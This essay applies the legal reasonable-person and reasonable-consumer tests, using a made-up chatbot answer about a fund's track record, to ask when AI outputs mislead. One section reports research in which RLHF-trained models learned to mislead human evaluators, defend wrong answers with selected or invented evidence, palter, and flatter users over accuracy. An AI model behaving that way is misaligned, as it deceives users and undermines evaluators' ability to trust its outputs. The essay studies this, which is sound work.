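# The Reasonable Person and the Average Consumer as Tests of Whether AI Outputs Mislead

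## Judging by an imagined person's reaction

Courts and regulators often settle a dispute by asking how an imagined person would act or react. In negligence law, this person is the reasonable person, whose conduct sets the level of care people owe one another. American courts judge whether a commercial statement is deceptive by asking whether it would mislead a reasonable consumer. European courts use the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, reasonably observant and circumspect. When a statement reaches people who are easier to mislead than most, for instance because of age or illness, the imagined person may be a typical member of that group. These are all idealized responders, meaning imagined people with a certain amount of knowledge, attention and skill whose reactions settle a question.

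Chatbots now answer the public's questions about money and health, and an answer can mislead without containing a false statement. Whether the reasonable person and average consumer tests can identify such answers depends partly on what it means to judge something by an imagined person's reaction.

### The Harbour Fund

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether the Harbour Fund is safe, and the chatbot replies, "The Harbour Fund has never had a losing year." That is true, but the fund is two years old. Suppose also that 1,000 adults read the answer and 220 of them conclude that the fund has a long record. That belief is their takeaway, the belief a person forms from a statement whether or not the words literally say it.

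| Readers | Number | Believe the fund has a long record | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 75 or over | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Finance professionals | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 750 | 138 | 18.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 220 | 22% |

Some of the 220 might have believed the same without the chatbot's help, which only a control group could show.

### Why a joke is funny

A joke is funny if suitable people would laugh at it, and unfunny if none of them would. Philosophers call such a property response-dependent, meaning that a thing has it because certain people would react to it in a certain way under stated conditions. Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, traces the term to Mark Johnston, who introduced it in 1989 for concepts such as red. On this account, a thing is red if, and only if, it would look red under normal conditions, and anyone who understands the concept can know this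 without an experiment. Humour may be an even clearer case. In an abstract on PhilArchive, the philosopher Patrick Todd writes that clearly nothing could show that everything people have ever laughed at was unfunny.

Reactions can also merely be evidence of a property. People who look at a table from several sides will usually judge correctly whether its top is square, but their judgement does not make it square, and measuring it can prove them wrong. The philosopher Crispin Wright uses colour and shape to illustrate this contrast, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* traces to Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others, but Euthyphro thinks that the gods' love makes an act pious, while Socrates thinks that the gods love the act because it is already pious. Piety and the gods' love match perfectly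 on either view, so a perfect match between a property and a reaction cannot show which of them explains the other.

The Harbour Fund answer involves both relations. The fund's age is like the shape of the table, because the fund would still be two years old even if all 1,000 readers thought it old. What the answer conveys is closer to the joke, since it is hard to see what it could convey beyond the beliefs readers would form from it. A misleading statement is one that is likely to produce a false takeaway, so whether a statement misleads depends on both what its audience would take away and whether that is true. The 220 are only evidence of how the imagined reader would react. On a response-dependent view, the imagined reader's reaction makes the answer misleading.

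People want to say that a thing looks red because it is red, just as they say that an audience laughed because the joke was funny. Johnston himself saw that if being red is only a tendency to look red, this explanation seems empty. Pettit, who developed an alternative with Frank Jackson, suggests that "red" may refer to an ordinary physical property, such as the way a surface reflects light, and that the appearance only explains why the property has that name. In the chatbot's case, "misleading" would refer to whatever in the answer causes the false belief, presumably the missing age, and readers' mistakes would be the means of finding it. The choice between these views has some practical importance, because a developer who wants to fix the answer needs to know that the age is missing, while a regulator who wants to stop it may need to know only its effect on readers.

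### Who responds, under what conditions, and with what reaction

According to *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (1995), a response-dependent account identifies an attribute with a disposition to produce specified responses in specified beings under specified conditions. Somebody has to decide what to specify in each case, and the Harbour Fund example shows how much these decisions matter. The answer misleads one in 25 finance professionals and two in five readers aged 75 or over. The conditions might be a customer glancing at a phone, or the same customer at a desk with the fund's documents open. The response that counts might be believing that the fund has a long record, believing further that it is safe, deciding to invest, or simply approving of the answer. A customer can have one of these responses without the others, for example by believing in the long record but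 keeping the money in a savings account.

Creating good conditions for a judgement can also change the thing being judged. The standard example is a chameleon that is red in a dark room but turns green under the light needed to judge its colour fairly. Wright deals with this by comparing colour and judgement only where the good conditions already hold. Chatbots raise a similar problem because they compose an answer for each person who asks. If we replace the hurried customer with a careful one who asks how long the fund has been running, the chatbot may well say. Wright's remedy would leave the hurried customer's answer unjudged, so a test for chatbots works better if it keeps the answer fixed and varies only the reader.

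### How much to idealize

A useful test needs a responder whom some statements would mislead and others would not. Nothing would mislead a responder who knows everything. They would already know when the Harbour Fund opened, so the chatbot's sentence could not give them a false belief about it. At the other extreme, every statement would mislead a responder who accepts every suggestion a sentence could carry.

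A regulator can also make the test useless in a less obvious way, by writing the verdict into the description of the imagined person. If the regulator defined that person as attentive enough to avoid false conclusions, the bank would win every case. Wright rules out such "whatever-it-takes" conditions because they guarantee a correct judgement, so we learn nothing about what the judgement contributes. He asks for conditions that are statistically normal and can be stated without mentioning the answer. For colour, these include daylight, ordinary eyesight and attention.

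Lawyers do not fully follow him, because the people they imagine are partly models of how people ought to behave. Rane (2024) stresses in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* that the reasonable person is not the average person. The average driver may occasionally text at the wheel, which a reasonable driver would not do. When the same approach is applied to audiences, assuming a more knowledgeable or careful reader shifts some of the checking from the speaker to the audience. Counting readers cannot settle how much checking customers should do, because that is a question of fairness.

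### False, misleading and deceptive

A statement is false if it doesn't match the facts, whatever anyone believes after hearing it, but even a true statement can mislead. An entry on PhilPapers retells the story of Saint Athanasius, whose pursuers met him rowing on a river, failed to recognize him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement made in order to mislead.

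"Deceptive" often implies intent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional, and they use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent. In one of the entry's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. These philosophers would say that she misled him without deceiving him, while other philosophers would call it inadvertent deception. Deceiving also requires producing a false belief, so someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has lied but has only tried to deceive. Legal usage is looser, and American consumer law can treat a practice as deceptive even if nobody meant to deceive.

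The question of intent is hard even to state for a chatbot. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attributes an "effective intent" to AI systems, meaning the outcomes that a system in fact prioritizes. It contrasts this with the view of Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, who hold that such systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense and look to the designers' intent instead. A test based only on the audience does not have to settle this dispute, because the 220 readers hold the same false belief whether the bank planned the omission or the chatbot produced it by chance.

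### Imagined actors and imagined audiences

The imagined person can be an actor, used to judge what a careful person would have done, or an audience, used to judge what a person like this would have believed. Rane finds both in American law. In negligence cases the imagined person is an actor, and courts ask whether a reasonable person would have taken a precaution that the defendant left out.

Contract cases often depend on how a reasonable listener would have understood the speaker. In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.* (1907), an employee told the company's president that he would leave unless he had a contract for the following year. The president replied, "go ahead, you're all right", and told him not to worry. The employee stayed and later lost his job. The president said he had never meant to renew the contract, but the court held the company to it because a reasonable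 listener could have taken his words as a renewal. The same test protects speakers from unreasonable interpretations. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (2000), the plaintiff claimed a Harrier jet that a television commercial had jokingly offered for reward points. He lost because no objective person could reasonably have taken the offer as real.

For the Harbour Fund, the actor question is whether a careful adviser, or a careful bank setting up a chatbot, would have made sure the answer included the fund's age. The audience question is whether the imagined customer would believe that the fund has a long record. The two questions can have different answers, because a bank could take every sensible precaution and still put out a sentence that many readers misunderstand, or be reckless and, by luck, mislead nobody.

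### Approval as the wrong reaction

Developers already train chatbots on people's reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to score well on those predictions. The raters are the audience, and their approval is the reaction that counts. This is risky when the answer itself influences whether they approve. If the chatbot's reply has led a rater to believe that the Harbour Fund has a long record, the rater has good reason to find the reply helpful.

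In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by giving people three minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text, and paying them more for correct judgements. In one version of the experiment, training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 percentage points but barely changed how often the model was right. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The trained model had become better at defending mistakes, for instance by selecting or inventing evidence. The models were small and are now old, so these figures don't show how large the effect is in current systems, but it can arise whenever raters cannot check everything.

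Liang and colleagues found that paltering also increased with this kind of training. One of their examples is a statement the Harbour Fund's bank could have made: "Historically, the fund has demonstrated strong returns", with no mention of the high risks. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF in a simulated shop. After training, more than 80% of answers earned the top satisfaction score, while paltering increased by 57.8%. The loss associated with a palter also grew, from 0.49 to 0.89, on a scale where a purchase that lacks the feature the shopper wanted counts as −1 and the cheapest suitable purchase counts as 1.

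A language model did the labelling in that study. It matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases, but human annotators who labelled the same kind of material hardly agreed with one another (their agreement score was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This disagreement matters when choosing which reaction to judge by. Asking people whether a text is misleading gives their opinions of it, which may be a poor guide to what it has led them to believe.

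People can approve of an answer even when they suspect it is wrong. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, although they perceived the invented answers as less accurate than genuine information. According to research collected in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), raters also tend to reward length, an assertive tone and agreement with their own views.

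In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the four versions, and they rated the accurate one as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. A developer who went by their ratings would have dropped the most accurate version. The accuracy figures come from separate benchmark questions, however, so the study does not show that the flattering versions misled these participants.

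When people give their ratings also matters. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) trained shopping assistants on the ratings of simulated customers. When the customers rated the assistant straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero. When they rated it after learning how the purchase had turned out, both rose. A smaller test with human participants also favoured the assistants trained on the later ratings.

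## The reasonable person in negligence law

Customers' ratings are a poor test of a chatbot's answers partly because they depend on what each customer knows and notices. English judges faced a similar problem in 1837, when a man whose haystack had burned down two cottages asked them to judge him by his own abilities. They refused and compared him with an imagined prudent man. The reasonable person of modern negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, goes back to that comparison.

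### The haystack

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the defendant, Menlove, had built a haystack near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages that Vaughan rented out. Opinions differed about the risk of fire from the state of the hay, but Menlove received repeated warnings over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the hay, but the hay ignited anyway, perhaps because of the chimney. The fire spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

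The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to act with the caution of a prudent man in the same circumstances, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove's lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, because nobody should be liable for the misfortune of lacking "the highest order of intelligence". He added that people's prudence varies too much for anyone to say what ordinary prudence is. To support this, he quoted the trial judge, who had said in an earlier case about bills of exchange that he never could understand what would excite "the suspicion of a prudent man".

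Chief Justice Tindal thought Menlove's own rule was the vague one. People's judgement is "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", he said, so a rule based on it would be no rule at all. Juries had also long applied the prudent man's standard in cases about borrowed property. A borrower who left the stable door open had to pay for the horse if thieves took it.

The judges relied on fairness as well as certainty. They started from the principle that people must use their property without injuring other people's. If Menlove had won, Vaughan would have borne the loss caused by Menlove's poor judgement, although he had no control over where the haystack stood or how long it stayed there. People can expect ordinary care from their neighbours, but they can hardly find out how clever each neighbour is and plan for it.

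Menlove was a bad example of the person his lawyer described. One judge thought he was obviously thinking of his insurance when he said he would chance it, which sounds more like a gamble than a failure to understand. The court therefore did not have to deal with a defendant who had done his best and fallen short. Its rule still covers such a person, so a bank could not rely solely on its engineers having honestly done their best with the Harbour Fund chatbot.

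### Which traits the imagined person shares with the defendant

Courts place the imagined person in the defendant's circumstances, which include some of the defendant's own traits. Rane quotes the first *Restatement of Torts* (1934), an influential summary of American law, which required everyone except children and insane persons to behave as "a reasonable man under like circumstances" would. Courts usually compare a child with a careful child of similar age, intelligence and experience. Later editions of the *Restatement* hold adults with a mental illness to the ordinary standard.

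Courts adjust the standard for physical disability. A blind pedestrian has to be as careful as a reasonable person who cannot see, which might mean using a cane. Professional skill raises the standard, because courts compare a surgeon with competent surgeons and would not excuse a mistake just because an ordinary person would have made it too. Courts generally make no allowance for poor judgement, clumsiness or low intelligence.

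Tindal's comparison was slightly odd, since the length of a foot is easy to measure and courts do make allowances for people's bodies. They may do so partly because a disability is easier to prove than bad judgement, which any defendant could plead after an accident. Other people can also often see that they are dealing with a child or a blind person and take more care, but nobody in the cottages could have seen how well Menlove understood hay.

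A court must also decide what the reasonable person knows. In *Blyth v. Birmingham* (1856), a severe frost dislodged a water company's fire plug and water escaped. One of the judges asked whether any man could have foreseen the accident, and the householder's lawyer replied that "a scientific man" could have. The court decided for the company. A bank could not defend itself over the Harbour Fund by arguing that an ordinary person would not have known the facts, because it sells investments for a living and knows when its own fund opened. It should be compared with another bank that knows this, and the standard is the same even though the defendant is a company.

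### The Hand formula

Even a prudent person does not take every possible precaution. According to CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter in a casebook for law students, the thing to look for is a precaution that the defendant could have taken and didn't. Judge Learned Hand proposed a way of deciding whether the defendant should have taken it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. His test, now known as the Hand formula, is what Perry (2023) calls the conventional definition of reasonableness. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

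B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the added probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss if the harm occurs.

In the Harbour Fund case, the precaution is to add the fund's age to the chatbot's answer. Suppose checking and updating the figures costs the bank 20,000 dollars a year. Each year 100,000 people ask about the fund, and one in 1,000 of them invests wrongly because the age is missing and loses 400 dollars. The expected loss across those 100 people is 40,000 dollars. The precaution costs half as much as the harm it would prevent, so the bank is negligent if it leaves the age out.

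The result depends on how many bad investments the extra words would prevent. Some customers would ignore the words, and others would have bought the fund whatever the chatbot told them.

| Version of the example | Cost of adding the age | Loss it would prevent | Negligent to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $20,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| The age would stop only 40% of the bad investments | $20,000 | $16,000 | No |
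| Only one customer in 4,000 invests wrongly | $20,000 | $10,000 | No |

The share of readers who believe that the fund has a long record could be 22% in every row. The formula counts losses, so an answer can mislead a fifth of its readers without being negligent if few of them act on it. It measures whether the answer is worth fixing rather than whether it misleads. A customer who sued would also have to satisfy the rules about careless statements.

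Who loses the money also doesn't affect the calculation. If customers aged 75 or over made all 100 bad investments, the expected loss would still be 40,000 dollars. The formula also doesn't require anyone to compensate customers for risks that are too expensive to prevent. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that this encourages too much risky activity even when courts apply the formula perfectly. If adding the fund's age cost 50,000 dollars, the bank could leave it out and let its customers lose 40,000 dollars every year. Since the bank would not bear that loss, it would have less reason to ask whether a chatbot should answer questions about investments at all.

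Some critics reject weighing the burden of precautions against the harm. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) describes a Kantian view in which people are free and equal, and it is wrong to expose them to a significant risk for one's own purposes without their consent. On the strictest version, the burden of avoiding the risk is irrelevant. It is hard to say which risks are significant. Some Kantians could consider both the probability and the size of the harm, and others mainly the probability. Jaeger finds some support for focusing on probability in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), where Lord Oaksey said that a careful man guards against risks that are "reasonably likely to happen".

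This view is usually stricter than the Hand formula, but it can also be more lenient. If a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 400 dollars is insignificant, the bank may leave out the fund's age even if adding it would cost almost nothing. Under the formula, the bank should add it, because a very cheap precaution is worth taking even against a very small risk.

American juries seldom have to choose between these theories, because nobody explains the theories to them. *On Determining Negligence* (Gilles, 2001) describes a large gap between appellate cases and standard jury instructions. Appellate cases typically interpret negligence in terms of costs and benefits, while the instructions typically tell jurors to apply the reasonable person standard without defining it. Jurors also rarely receive figures like those for the Harbour Fund, so they would have to guess most of the numbers even if they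 knew the formula.

### Common conduct and good conduct

Defendants can argue that they followed common practice, but this does not always excuse them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that a weather broadcast would have warned of. Tug owners did not generally supply radios. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but he denied that common practice sets the standard, as Arbel (2025) recounts in *The Generative Reasonable Person*. Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

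Oliver Wendell Holmes had taken a similar position in 1903, when he wrote that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done". On this view, common practice is usually a good guide to what is reasonable but can be wrong, just as people's opinions about the shape of a table can be wrong. Others think that common practice at least partly determines what is reasonable, so the standard would change if people began to behave differently.

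One argument for letting people's actual behaviour set the standard is that people can observe what others do, but can only guess what a judge will later think they should have done. Another is that a trade may know things about its work that a court does not. Arbel cites a historian's account in which negligence law originally tied fault to what a community expected, well before economists began to describe fault as a comparison of costs.

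The drawback of relying on industry custom is that an entire trade can be careless. *Tort Law as a Public Good* (Hemel, 2016) explains how this could happen even if every business and customer were rational. Finding out whether a precaution is worth its cost takes money, and the answer may not benefit any single business enough to justify paying for it. If one bank paid for a study of whether chatbots should mention a fund's age, its competitors could use the results for free. Every bank might therefore wait for another to pay, and their chatbots would leave out the age even though including it would be worthwhile. Hemel takes this as a reason for courts to look beyond industry custom.

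But an ideal that ignored ordinary conduct would be too demanding. The legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky denies that reasonableness is determined by what most people do, but he also denies that negligence law requires people to excel. The bank would not be negligent merely because an exceptional adviser would have spent an hour discussing the customer's savings.

Tobia (2018) argues that the idea of reasonableness is partly statistical and partly prescriptive. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, describes the survey he used to test this. He asked over 200 people about 13 quantities of legal interest, including how many weeks late a building project finishes, how much notice a landlord gives before entering a flat, and what interest a lender charges. Some participants estimated the average amount, some the ideal amount and others a reasonable amount. The reasonable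 amounts fell between the average and ideal ones. For instance, if people thought that building projects finished ten weeks late on average and should ideally finish on time, they might call a four-week delay reasonable.

This result fits Tobia's theory, but it does not show that each person combines the average with the ideal. The combined answers would also have fallen in between if half the participants had given the average and the other half the ideal. The survey also does not show what makes an amount ideal. People might be thinking of privacy when they judge the landlord's notice, and of fairness or their own budgets when they judge the loan. A number of weeks is also easier to judge than a decision to leave a fact out of an answer.

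### How ordinary people judge negligence

Juries often decide what is reasonable. To study what persuades them, Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, asked 99 people in the United States to act as jurors in four invented cases. In one case, a man was burned in a road accident because a transport company had not bought chemical trucks with reinforced sides. Participants read that either 10% or 90% of those in the company's position would have bought the safer trucks. They also read that these trucks would prevent an expected loss of $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more than the ones the company had chosen.

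Participants found the defendant negligent in 77% of cases when 90% of others would have taken the precaution, and in 49% when only 10% would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made no statistically significant difference. Participants had read a standard jury instruction on negligence and had to answer a question about it correctly before continuing, so they are unlikely to have missed the legal definition.

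The contrast between 90% and 10% is arguably starker than that between 75,000 and 25,000 dollars, so in a second experiment, with 111 participants, Jaeger made the expected loss either nine times the cost of the precaution or one ninth of it. This still had no significant effect. The effect of other people's conduct was smaller than before but still significant, with 77% finding negligence in one condition and 59% in the other. When Arbel later repeated the first experiment with language models, common practice affected their responses more than cost did.

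However, only 19 of the first 99 participants followed common practice in all four of their cases, and only five followed the Hand formula in all four. When a precaution was both uncommon and too expensive to be worthwhile, 42% still found the defendant negligent for not taking it. Some of them may have wanted the company to pay for the injury whether or not it was at fault.

Jaeger's later work gives costs a larger role. He suspected that the striking percentages in the earlier study might have overshadowed other factors, so he left them out and ran five new experiments with 1,046 people. In one case, a farmer could choose between a safe method and a cheaper one that might send a landslide onto a neighbour's barn. Participants judged the farmer more harshly when the safe method cost less than the expected damage, as the Hand formula implies. They also judged the farmer more harshly when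 the landslide was more probable, even if the safe method cost far more than the expected damage. They still did so when told which choice a cost-benefit comparison favoured, so arithmetic mistakes cannot explain the result.

Jaeger also reviews a study by Choshen-Hillel, Guttel and Harel that supports the idea that costs have some influence. They asked people about a farmer whose spray could damage a neighbour's trees. Participants were more likely to call the spraying unreasonable when the expected damage exceeded the benefit. But they were harsher on a farmer who sprayed to earn an extra 5,000 dollars than on one who sprayed to avoid losing the same amount.

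These experiments suggest that a jury in the Harbour Fund case would want to know what other banks' chatbots tell their customers. If nine in ten give a fund's age, leaving it out will look careless. If only one in ten does, many jurors may excuse the bank, even though the precaution costs half as much as the harm it would prevent. That would be hard to reconcile with *The T.J. Hooper*. Jaeger concludes that other people's conduct should be part of the standard. His experiments alone cannot establish this, because they show how people judge, not whether they judge well.

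Calculating the costs carefully may not help the bank either. In Jaeger's experiments, a favourable balance of costs and benefits had a clearer effect when the defendant was an individual than when it was a company. Earlier research by the economist Kip Viscusi found that people often wanted to punish companies for making such calculations explicitly. A jury might therefore be angry to see a memo in which the bank compared its customers' losses with the cost of adding a few words, even if an economist might find the comparison persuasive.

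People also have trouble ignoring things that should not count in law. Jaeger cites experiments in which the defendant's state of mind influenced verdicts on negligence, so jurors might have had some sympathy for Menlove if he was honest. In other experiments, people's opinion of a precaution depended on the outcome, which the defendant could not have known when deciding whether to take it.

### Is the standard circular?

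Suppose a judge finds the bank negligent because a reasonable bank would have mentioned the fund's age. When asked how she knows, she replies that leaving it out would have been unreasonable. She could have reached the same verdict without imagining a reasonable bank. Critics suspect that the standard generally works this way, and that the reasonable person is whoever acts or reacts as the judge thinks right. If so, the judge is writing the verdict into the description of the imagined person, as in Wright's "whatever-it-takes" conditions.

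Arbel concedes that this may be close to the modern view, on which the reasonable person is "a man fashioned in the judge's image". The usual way to avoid this is to define the reasonable person partly by something that does not depend on the verdict. The Hand formula does this, because one can estimate the $20,000 and $40,000 before deciding whether the bank was negligent. Common practice does too, since anyone can count how many chatbots mention a fund's age.

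The judge's opinion still matters on some questions, such as whether a customer's lost sleep counts as a loss, or whether a bank should compare itself with other banks or with human advisers. But these questions are narrower than whether the bank was negligent, and the parties can argue about them separately.

Using the Hand formula to escape the circle also changes the role of the reasonable person. If a precaution is reasonable because it costs less than the harm it prevents, then a reasonable person takes it for that reason, just as Socrates' gods love pious acts because they are already pious. The imagined person's reaction no longer makes an act negligent and is only a vivid way of stating the result. If common practice sets the standard instead, people's conduct does help to make an act negligent, but the objection about careless trades returns.

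Another reply is that a circular definition can be harmless if the people who apply it share a sense of what it means. Tindal relied on this when he observed that juries had always been able to tell whether someone had been as careful as a prudent man. Jaeger's first experiment gives him some support. Participants' verdicts shifted by 28 percentage points depending on a fact about other people's conduct, so they were not simply stating opinions they already held. But people can agree and still be wrong, so a shared sense of reasonableness makes verdicts more predictable without showing that they are right.

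### Whose outlook the reasonable person has

In 1837 the imagined person was a prudent man, and critics think the standard is still male in substance. The legal scholar Mayo Moran, whom Arbel quotes, wrote in 2003 that the reasonable person often bears "a rather suspicious similarity to the judge". If judges have mostly come from one part of society, they may judge ordinary behaviour by that group's norms, making people with other experiences appear unreasonable.

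Safety is one example, since, as Jaeger notes, the law has often defined reasonable care from a male perspective, and the view that a workplace should be equally safe for men and women has emerged only recently. An employer who imagines a reasonable man walking to a dark car park at night might see little need for lighting. Patel and colleagues report that scholars expect similar differences elsewhere. Men and women may disagree about whether a mistake about consent to sexual touching was reasonable, and Black and white people may disagree about whether a police stop was reasonable.

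A 2020 psychology study by Ain Simpson and colleagues found that people judging someone else's harmful act relied more on what they would have done themselves than on the standard of a reasonably prudent person. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson linked contract disputes to false consensus bias, the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own view. Arbel cites both works, along with a 2024 analysis that emphasized how much judges' ideas of the reasonable person vary with life experience.

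The objection that projection favours dominant groups assumes that the people who judge are unrepresentative of the population. If judges and jurors came evenly from the whole population, their projections would differ, and verdicts would be inconsistent without leaning in one direction. The assumption is more plausible for a single judge than for a jury, but juries are only a partial remedy. Arbel points out that the way courts select jurors affects the result, and that most disputes never reach a jury.

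Judging people entirely by their own outlook would not solve the problem, because a man who honestly saw no danger in how he treated women could then set his own standard of care, as Menlove wanted to do with his haystack. Moran does not propose this, and the subtitle of her book describes an "egalitarian reconstruction" of the objective standard. One could keep a common standard but ask whether it gives everyone's safety equal weight, as the workplace example suggests.

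Arbel also wants judges to compare their intuitions with evidence about what ordinary people think. A judge could still depart from the evidence, but only openly. This would help keep judges from projecting their own views onto the reasonable person, although a survey's overall result can also reflect the outlook of a dominant group. A judge who looked only at the overall result for the Harbour Fund would not see that the answer misled the oldest readers far more often than the rest.

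Without evidence, a judge would probably rely on her own reading. An experienced judge may read a sentence about investment returns much as the finance professionals did, and so miss what it suggests to other people. Arbel raises the same worry about the fighter jet in *Leonard v. Pepsico*, because the commercial was aimed at teenagers and the judge had no good way to find out what they thought.

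## The reasonable consumer in American deception law

For much of the twentieth century, a sales claim could break American law because it would fool very trusting people, even if it would not fool a judge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive selling, now asks what a reasonable consumer would believe. But it allows that consumer to be hurried and inattentive, and it can find a claim deceptive even if most people understand it correctly.

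### The ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous

The best-known statement of the older rule comes from the Second Circuit's *Florence Mfg. Co. v. J. C. Dowd & Co* (1910), in which the maker of "Keepclean" brushes sued a rival that sold "Sta-Kleen" toothbrushes. Neither company could own its name as a trademark, because both names described the goods. But the rival printed its name in the same red letters and in the same place on the box, and Judge Coxe thought customers could easily confuse the two. He wrote that the law is not there to protect experts, and that the people it must protect include "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous", who buy on general impressions.

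Congress created the FTC in 1914, and at first the agency could act only against unfair methods of competition. The Supreme Court took this to require harm to a competitor, so in 1938 Congress amended the law to forbid deceptive practices as well. Coxe had used his phrase to protect one brush maker's trade from another, but in *Aronberg v. FTC* (1942) the Seventh Circuit used it to protect buyers. The sellers in that case had advertised drugs for menstrual pain as harmless, although the doses were large enough to endanger health (Preston and Richards, 1986, *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*). The Supreme Court had taken a similar view in 1937, writing in a case about "free" encyclopedias that laws "are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious."

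Somebody can misunderstand almost any sentence, so a rule that protected every credulous reader would condemn honest sellers too. In *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), the FTC said that a claim is not deceptive merely because an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it unreasonably. It gave the example of the few people who may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The case concerned Swim-Ezy, an inflatable swimming aid worn under clothing, which the seller called "invisible". The FTC thought it absurd to take this to mean that nobody could notice the device once it was inflated.

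Kirchner lost part of the case. According to the appeal decision on Justia, the FTC ordered him to stop claiming that people who could not swim could use the device in deep water, and that it would protect them from dangers such as sudden cramps. The appeals court upheld the order. Consumers who believed these false safety claims would also be mistaken, but their mistake would hardly be outlandish.

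### The test of 1983

The FTC (1983) first set out its view of deception in one place in a letter to Congressman John Dingell, known as the Policy Statement on Deception. To be deceptive under the statement, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect a decision they make.

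The FTC adopted this test in *Cliffdale Associates* (1984), a case about a fuel-saving device, and printed the letter as an appendix. Courts use the same elements. The Eleventh Circuit applied them to a seller of phone-card vending machines whose disclosure statements left out the 20 to 30 complaints it received each day about poor sales.

The FTC takes the meaning of an express claim from its words. To identify an implied claim, it examines the whole message, including which phrases stand next to each other. For example, Listerine's label said the mouthwash killed germs "by millions on contact" immediately before it mentioned colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that the label presented the mouthwash as a treatment for them. If the message alone does not settle what it implies, the FTC asks for other evidence, such as a survey or expert testimony.

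Omissions are harder to judge because no seller can mention everything. The FTC accepts that a seller may leave out useful information. An omission becomes deceptive when the seller's words or conduct create a false expectation that the missing fact would have corrected, even if everything the seller said is true. For instance, a dealer who sells a nearly new car at close to its list price leads some buyers to assume that it hasn't been used in a way that might have damaged it, so the dealer must disclose any such use.

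In a case about souvenirs, the FTC was less willing to assume what buyers believed. Its lawyers alleged that a company selling unmarked goods in Alaska had led customers to think that Alaskan natives had made them by hand. The FTC dismissed the complaint because the lawyers had not shown that customers assumed this, and the FTC could not tell whether they did by looking at the goods.

The FTC asks whether a consumer's interpretation of a claim is reasonable. A claim can have more than one reasonable interpretation, and if one of them is false, the seller is liable for it. Sellers may exaggerate in ways that nobody takes seriously, which lawyers call puffery. But the FTC rejected this defense for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because in context the phrase made the claim that the antenna was superior more believable. When a seller targets a particular group, such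 as the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would interpret the claim.

### Net impression and small print

The FTC judges a message by its net impression, which is the takeaway from the whole message, including its layout, omissions and disclaimers. Borrowing a court's words, it looks at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". In a case about the painkiller Anacin, the FTC found that many of the advertisements conveyed that the drug's superiority was proven, even though they generally did not use the word "established".

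Preston and Richards point out that whether an advertisement is deceptive depends on how the customer's understanding of it compares with the product. If the product is blue and the advertisement leads a customer to think it is green, the advertisement is deceptive whatever its words. A false advertisement does not deceive a customer who misreads it and happens to end up with a true belief.

A disclaimer therefore helps only if it changes the takeaway. The FTC gives several examples from its earlier cases:

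| Main message | Qualification | Did it cure the message? |
|---|---|---|
| A headline about a survey of microwave service agencies | Small print: the survey covered only agencies authorized by the manufacturer | No |
| A claim that the survey covered independent technicians | Small print: "Litton and one other brand" | Yes, because the point had limited relevance |
| A possibly misleading headline about a contest | Text that people had to read in order to enter | Yes |
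| Listerine means fewer colds | A routine statement that it does not prevent colds absolutely | No |
| Sales talk that led car buyers to ignore their contracts | A contract term making credit insurance optional | No |

The contest rules worked because nobody could enter without reading them. Small print usually fails because people skip it. The FTC accepts that in many circumstances reasonable consumers do not read a whole advertisement and may glance only at the headline. Menlove could hardly have defended himself by saying that he had paid little attention to the warnings about his haystack. Deception law is more forgiving of inattention because an advertiser chooses what goes in the headline and can expect people to read it quickly.

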